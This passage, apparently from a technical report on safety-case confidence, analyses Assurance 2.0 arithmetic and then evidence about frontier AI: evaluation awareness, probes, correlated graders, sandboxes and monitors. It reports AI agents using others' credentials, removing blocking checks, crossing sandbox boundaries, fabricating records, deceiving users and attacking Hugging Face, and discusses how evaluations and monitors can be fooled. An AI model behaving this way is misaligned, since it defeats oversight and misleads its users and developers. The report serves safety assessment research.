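These examples show that the methods can fail, but they don't show how often. Graydon and Holloway accept that a method might be wrong in unusual cases and still be useful overall, but think its proposers should have to demonstrate this. They found only one experiment, in which 31 master's students assessed steps in arguments. The method's answers differed from the students' answers by about as much as the students' answers differed when they repeated the task. The experiment did not establish whether either set of answers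 was right.

The main counterexamples concern hidden weaknesses, conflicting evidence and the division of hazards. They do not test what happens when two favourable pieces of evidence share an error, so a method could pass all of them and still count the same test results twice.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby reply to this critique with Assurance 2.0, their approach to building and assessing safety cases. Assessors first look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong, and resolve them or show that the remaining risk is negligible. They then check that the argument is logically sound, and calculate confidence only after that.

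To weigh an item of evidence E for a claim C, they consider measures such as

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)],

which the statistician I. J. Good proposed. It is zero if the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and rises as the evidence separates the two possibilities better.

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident before testing that the trip program is correct. A clean series of tests with gradual pressure rises has a 99% chance of occurring if the program is correct and a 90% chance if it is not. The tests raise confidence to only 95.4%. A report that gives only this final figure could make the tests look impressive. The ratio of the two chances, 1.1, shows that the tests hardly distinguish a correct program from an incorrect one.

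Once the evidence has passed this check, Bloomfield and Rushby use the probability of a claim given the evidence as their confidence in that claim. To combine the figures for smaller claims, they take an average weighted by risk if the claims concern separate hazards. If the claims describe steps that must all succeed, as in one safety case for a frontier AI model, they multiply the confidence in each step given the steps before it.

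Assessors can combine diverse evidence about one claim by considering all the ways the claim could be false and estimating what share of these concerns each item removes. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. If the two items are independent, the remaining doubts multiply to 0.5% (5% × 10%), leaving 99.5% confidence.

When the items may be dependent, the method gives a range from the worst case, in which the weaker item removes only concerns that the stronger has already removed, to the best case, in which the two remove different concerns.

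| Confidence from each item | Complete overlap | Independent | Least possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.3% and 50% (the tests and proof of the algorithm) | 50% | 57.7% | 65.3% |
| 49% and 49% | 49% | 74% | 98% |
| 95% and 90% | 95% | 99.5% | 100% |

These limits hold for any degree of dependence, provided the figures for the individual items are right. They can fail if both figures omit a shared source of error. In the algorithm example, a 20% chance of a wrong specification reduced confidence to 46.1%, below the supposed minimum of 50%, because it also meant that the original figure for the proof was too high.

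Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply the result by their confidence in a sideclaim, an extra condition that must hold for the step to be valid. If they are only 90% confident that testing and static analysis are sufficiently diverse and independent, the combined 99.5% falls to about 89.5%. They conclude that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low. But testing alone gave 95%, so adding a favourable analysis has reduced confidence.

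This happens because the calculation gives no credit if the sideclaim is false. If the only worry is that the items overlap, the assessor could still use the 95% from testing. The total would then be 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99.1%. The harsher calculation makes sense only if a false sideclaim would also make the test results worthless.

Multiplying the doubts also counts the assessor's earlier confidence twice, as Bloomfield and Littlewood's definition of independent legs does. This happens because confidence in evidence is defined to include what the assessor believed beforehand. The multiplication would be correct if each figure measured only the share of the initial doubt that the item removed.

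### Whether the new method escapes the counterexamples

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the counterexamples do not apply to their method, mainly because of the checks that come before the calculation. An assessor would investigate the failed test as a defeater. Nobody would accept the claim about the hazard based on the worthless proof, so the argument would fail the logical check and the calculation would not begin.

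This answers those two cases well, but the answer comes from the procedure, not the formula. If 19 of 20 equally weighted claims have 95% confidence and the last has 5%, the average is still 90.5%, so the method is safe only if someone notices the weak claim first. That is easy at 5%, but if the last claim has 70% confidence, an assessor might accept it as true and then see an average of nearly 94%. Bloomfield and Rushby expect assessors to examine the individual figures as well, which would reveal the weakness.

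The new formula helps with an incomplete hazard list. In it, the list's completeness is a sideclaim, so confidence in the system's safety cannot exceed confidence in the list. With Zhao and colleagues' figures, confidence in safety would be 76.5% if confidence in the list were 85%, and only 0.09% if confidence in the list were 0.1%.

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example in which one claim has 95% confidence and another has 50%, for an average of 72.5%. If analysts split the stronger claim into ten parts, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived because ten smaller test campaigns would each give less confidence than the whole. However, this objection does not apply to Graydon and Holloway's hazard example, where the evidence stayed the same when the hazard boundaries changed. Weighting each claim by the risk it covers is a better answer.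 If the stronger claim covers half the risk, its ten parts together still cover half, and the average stays at 72.5%.

Most of the published counterexamples therefore don't apply to the method when assessors follow the whole procedure and choose sensible weights. The method has not yet met the larger demand for evidence that different assessors would reach similar figures, or that the figures would predict which systems fail. Bloomfield and Rushby present the calculation as an addition to their logical checks that helps assessors compare costs and find weak parts of an argument.

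### Listing the errors that would survive

An assessor can also compare two items without calculating anything, by listing the ways the claim could be false and asking whether each item would reveal them. A short list for the algorithm example might be:

| How the algorithm could be wrong | Would the tests reveal it? | Would the proof reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is wrong | Not if the expected results come from it | No |
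| It fails on a common input | Probably | Yes, if the proof is correct |
| It fails on a rare input | Probably not | Yes, if the proof is correct |
| The compiler translates it wrongly | Probably, if this affects common inputs | No |

Both items are likely to miss an error in the specification or a mistake in the proof that conceals a failure on a rare input. The assessor can therefore ask for a review of the proof and a separate check of the specification. The noisy-OR calculation justified only the review, because it had no term for an error in the specification.

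The list needs no general assumption about independence, and a favourable result elsewhere cannot hide an unanswered row. But "probably not" covers a wide range of probabilities, and the list does not show the combined effect of many small doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a static analyser that leaves minor issues for people to judge, where ten might be acceptable and a hundred might not. A list also omits any error that nobody has thought of, and different assessors may write different lists.

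Numbers are easier to interpret once the list exists. If the assessor puts the chance that the specification is wrong at 10%, and neither item would reveal the error, the two together cannot justify more than 90% confidence unless a wrong specification might still produce a correct algorithm. This limit depends on one estimate that people can discuss and try to reduce, whereas the 58% from noisy-OR depends on four estimates and an independence assumption that does not appear in the formula.

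Graydon and Holloway note that one argument may cite thousands of items of evidence, so complete lists may be impractical for large systems. An automated search like Hobbs and colleagues' could help assessors decide where to begin if the records also showed which specification each item used. Assessors could then write full lists for the claims in which confidence would fall most if a shared input turned out to be wrong.

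## Evidence about AI models from behaviour and from internals

A large language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts, and not from source code that specifies how it will behave. Nobody can draw a control flow graph that shows when the model will disobey an instruction, so developers mostly learn how it behaves by running it. For example, a developer might claim that a coding agent, a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, never disables a security control to finish its work. The developer could try to support this claim by watching what the agent does, by examining the computation that produces its actions, or both.

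### Running the model and looking inside it

In a behavioural evaluation, evaluators give a model tasks, then record and grade its actions. This is much like testing a conventional program, since they use the tasks they tried to draw a conclusion about untried ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three approaches, and the company holds that together they provide stronger evidence than any one alone.

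| Approach | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sets of tasks | Comparing models on known kinds of failure | A model may recognise the test |
| Observation during training and real use | Seeing behaviour on a wide range of real tasks | Rare failures take a long time to appear, and monitors miss some |
| Auditor agents, which vary the tasks and adapt to the model's responses | Searching for rare or dangerous failures | A search that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong places |

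OpenAI calls the fixed sets "static evals", but unlike static analysis, they involve running the model. Examples in its GPT-6.2 system cards (developers' published reports on their models) test whether agents bypass explicit denials, hide obstacles from users, expose sensitive data or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents.

All three approaches assess the model's behaviour, so they would be at most mechanistically independent by the York definition. OpenAI does not use the York terms; the comparison is this report's own.

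Examining a model's internals looks like a better candidate for conceptual independence. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations, such as whether the agent is concealing something. Like static analysis, probing examines how a result comes about. A probe might reveal that the agent left a security control alone only because it had recognised a test, which a record of its actions would not show.

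A probe only partly resembles static analysis, because activations exist only while the model runs. A path analysis covers every route on its graph, whereas researchers who apply a probe to 1,000 runs still have to generalise to the next one. A probe therefore belongs with testing, whether the criterion for a separate theory is the style of reasoning or whether the program is run. Studying the weights without running the model would be closer to static analysis.

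Probes may also rely on the same underlying data as behavioural tests. Probes are trained on labelled examples, and the labels often come from people or models that have judged behaviour. Suppose a grader regularly accepts "I paused the alerts to reduce noise" as harmless. The coding agent then passes its evaluation, and a probe trained on the same grades learns to classify the activations behind such actions as harmless too. The two results agree because of the same grading mistake. Researchers can reduce the overlap by training the probe on runs in which they instructed a model to conceal something, since they then know the right label without judging the behaviour. The probe may still fail on concealment that nobody requested.

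### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model behaves differently as a result, a whole set of evaluations can be wrong for the same reason, much as a faulty control flow graph can cause errors in both tests and a path analysis.

Suppose the claim about the coding agent is false, and each of ten evaluations has a 30% chance of missing the problem. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the agent recognises the whole set as artificial and behaves well throughout. Its chance of passing all ten is then about 5%, and ten more evaluations of the same kind would hardly lower it.

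Using real tasks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. OpenAI takes conversations from real use, removes identifying details and has different models continue them. When a task involves tools, a separate language model simulates their responses using a snapshot of the files and a record of the original session. Inconsistencies in these responses can reveal that the environment is artificial. The simulated tasks and the fixed sets therefore come from different sources, but both can fail because the model recognises that the environment is artificial. OpenAI also warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial.

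OpenAI studied metagaming, in which a model recognises a test and adjusts its behaviour. It found a case in which models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in production than in comparable evaluations, although one would expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI's experiments suggest that a model's beliefs about what the evaluation is testing help explain the gap.

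The results are harder to correct because recognition does not always make models look safer. If it did, an assessor could at least treat a test result as an upper limit on good behaviour. In the same study, models that did better in the evaluation also tended to do better in production, so the evaluation was useful for choosing between two models. But it gave the wrong failure rate for some of them, and a safety case usually needs that rate.

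Internal examination could provide backing evidence for the evaluations without addressing the safety claim directly. For example, a probe that detected when a model recognised a test would show which behavioural results deserve less trust. But if researchers trained the probe on runs in which the model had written that it was probably in a test, it might miss cases where the model recognised a test without saying so.

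### Auditing for hidden failures

OpenAI gives its auditor agents considerable computing power to search for misbehaviour. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked progress, trying to cross the boundaries of a sandbox (a restricted environment) to recover lost data, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. When an audit exposes a gap in the fixed evaluations, staff confirm the finding and build new evaluations for it.

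This is a sensible use of the findings, but it makes the two kinds of evidence less separate over time. A failure that the auditors never find may also lack a fixed evaluation, just as a hazard missing from a hazard list has neither a fault tree nor a test. Clean results from both the audits and the evaluations would then be only weak evidence that such failures are absent.

A controlled auditing exercise can compare behavioural and internal methods more directly. Researchers train models to have hidden faults, then ask investigators who don't know what the faults are to find them. Some investigators can only run the model, while others can also examine its activations. The most useful result for a safety case is the list of faults each group missed, because the group with the lower success rate may still find faults that the other cannot. The groups need equal time and the same access to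 training data, or differences in these will also affect the results. Even in a well-designed exercise, planted faults may be easier or harder to find than those that arise in ordinary training.

An unfavourable result can justify a decision without corroboration. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after in-house tests. Behavioural evidence showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and that it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI needed only one serious and credible failure to stop the release, whereas a claim that the model was safe would have depended on the tests having missed nothing important.

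### Graders that make the same mistakes

Evaluations produce far more transcripts than people can read, so developers often use language models to grade them. A grader is an oracle, and one faulty grader can distort the results of every evaluation that uses it. Adding more graders helps only if they make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Counting all agreement would make any two accurate models look dependent, since both usually give the right answer. If a question has four options and the three wrong ones are equally likely to be chosen, two models that err independently will agree in a third of the cases where both are wrong. More agreement than that suggests a shared source of error, though the paper notes that some wrong answers are closer to the truth and more accurate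 models may choose them more often. Goel and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that also uses agreement on correct answers and the probabilities that models assign to their answers.

Kim and colleagues found that models' errors were correlated, and substantially more so between models from the same developer or with the same architecture. The correlation was also higher between accurate models. A developer who replaces two graders with more accurate ones therefore gets fewer errors, but the new graders may share a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

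Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated what a panel of graders is worth. The average correlation between the errors of their ten judges was 0.21, and they concluded that the ten provided about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula for the average of n equally correlated measurements gives the same result:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

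With the same correlation, 100 judges would be as informative as about 4.6 independent judges, and no number of judges would be as informative as more than 4.8. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system was significantly better than another only when the analysis ignored shared errors.

The effective number doesn't determine how often all the judges will be wrong at once. If each judge errs on 10% of transcripts, a correlation of 0.21 means that a given pair errs together on 2.9%, compared with 1% under independence. But the same average correlation could come from a few transcripts that all ten judges get wrong, or from five judges that nearly always err together while the other five err independently. In the second case, the other five can usually at least force a tie, which shows that something needs checking. No vote can reveal a mistake that all ten make. Hossain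 and colleagues found that different voting methods work better for the two patterns. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the shared errors and choose the voting method before applying it to new data.

Using a different kind of grader may not make errors independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and decision models, which are cheaper and faster automatic judges, grade against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, Jev. A decision model from another vendor also had correlated errors on six of seven panels. In both cases, the automatic judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels.

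The study lists possible causes, including overly literal reading, unstated grading conventions, similar training, reluctance to give top marks, and disagreement among the human raters, but its data could not distinguish between them. Because the raters disagreed, some apparent errors may be cases where the human label was doubtful. The study included only two decision models, so the result is limited evidence about decision models in general. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a new type of grader will make different errors from existing ones.

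### Several safeguards and several items of evidence

Developers of AI models often describe several layers of protection, which are easy to confuse with several items of evidence. If an agent escapes from its sandbox, a second safeguard, such as a monitor, may still stop it. A second report on the sandbox might have revealed the weakness earlier, but it would not stop the agent, because evidence directly changes only what an assessor has reason to believe.

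OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection. If one fails, others can prevent harm, limit it or raise an alarm. The company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls once the model has wider access. It says that its agents' attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026 showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

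Each layer of protection needs its own evidence, and the evidence for different layers can be dependent even when the layers fail independently. Suppose tests show that a sandbox stops 99 of 100 escape attempts and a monitor detects 9 of 10 escapes. If the sandbox and monitor fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets past both. But if the model recognised both tests and held back, both figures are too favourable, however different the sandbox and the monitor are.

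Tests of a safeguard can also depend on what its designers already knew. In a post on long-running models, OpenAI describes using a small set of internal tasks in which a model had previously misbehaved to test a new monitoring system. When the tasks were replayed, the system caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be of low severity. This is good evidence that the system catches failures like the earlier ones. If the designers had built it around those failures, the replay would be much weaker evidence that it catches new ones.

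OpenAI points out that when a safeguard blocks an action, its staff learn less about what the model would have done without the safeguard. A long record without harm may therefore support the claim that the whole system is safe but add little support for the claim that the model itself is safe.

### How high confidence would have to be

Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for AI models in 2024 and noted that a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the York researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan draw on other industries' long use of safety cases to reconsider the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

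Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong evaluations suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
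4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

These four claims are not fully independent, because the third depends on the fourth. A developer can know that no attempt occurred only if an attempt would have been noticed. The second also partly depends on the fourth, because a model might reason its way to passing an evaluation without the evaluators seeing the reasoning. Evidence about training is the most independent of the four, since it concerns what the developer rewarded and not what the model later did. Apollo Research requires all four claims, so a long clean record cannot offset a serious doubt about detection.

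In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, to part of an argument that a model lacks the ability to cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To reach 95% confidence in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component. Adding the seven doubts of 0.7% gives a total doubt of 4.9%, and multiplying the confidences gives almost the same answer. If confidence in each component were 90%, multiplying would give only 48% confidence in the conclusion.

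Barrett and colleagues doubt that assessors can reach 99.3%, especially for judgements about future events, and they expect a complete safety case to be harder still. They leave open the possibility that the result would improve if several diverse arguments supported each component.

An extension of their example shows what diversity could contribute. Suppose two arguments support each component, each with 92% confidence. If the arguments are independent, the remaining doubt about the component is the product of their individual doubts. The next table shows the overall confidence when 1 percentage point of each argument's 8% doubt comes from a mistake they share.

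| Mistakes that the two arguments share | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 95.6% |
| A different mistake in each of the seven components | 90.0% |
| The same mistake in all seven components | 95.6% |

Two arguments at 92% can therefore replace one at 99.3%, but a 1% shared mistake in each component more than doubles the remaining doubt. In the last row, a single mistake affects every component, as evaluation awareness might. This adds only one way for the conclusion to fail, rather than the seven that separate mistakes would add. Dependence between components that must all hold can therefore increase confidence, even though dependence between the two arguments for a component reduces it.

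Barrett and colleagues also propose a way to obtain the individual probabilities. In the Delphi method, a panel of experts makes estimates, considers each other's reasoning and revises. Barrett and colleagues' version uses language models instead of experts, which makes the process easier to repeat and inspect. The work on correlated graders suggests caution, because the models may agree on the same wrong estimate every time. Barrett and colleagues separately recommend that outside challengers look for flaws in the safety case, which would give it some protection against its developers' blind spots.

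### Safety cases for training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed applying the idea before deployment, by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

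The technical guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should review the training data, track whether models recognise tests, set thresholds that block further progress, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to evade monitors that read it. This protects the reasoning as a source of evidence, because if training rewarded harmless-looking reasoning, a clean record of it would provide little evidence about the model's behaviour.

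Other guidelines concern the independence of people. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, explains that once the safety case is complete, someone else must write a dissent that looks for gaps and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond to the dissent. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run, and auditors must have enough access to check the case's contents. These reviewers could notice that two results depend on the same grader or the same artificial environment, but they do not supply a different kind of evidence. The alignment measurements that thezvi lists from the proposal include evaluations, backtesting and worst-case stress tests, which all rely on running the model.

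thezvi thinks the proposal would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full, but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is its reliance on listing risks, since a list cannot include a failure that nobody has imagined. By November, according to OpenAI, the company had introduced safety cases as one of its new processes and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

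Westover (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, arguing that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under strong pressure to let development continue, and they might approve a dangerous model. More evidence would not answer this objection unless someone could also explain why the evidence, taken together, would reveal the danger. The objection does not apply to arguments that a model cannot cause the harm, like the one Barrett and colleagues studied, but developers can use those arguments only while their models remain too weak to cause it.
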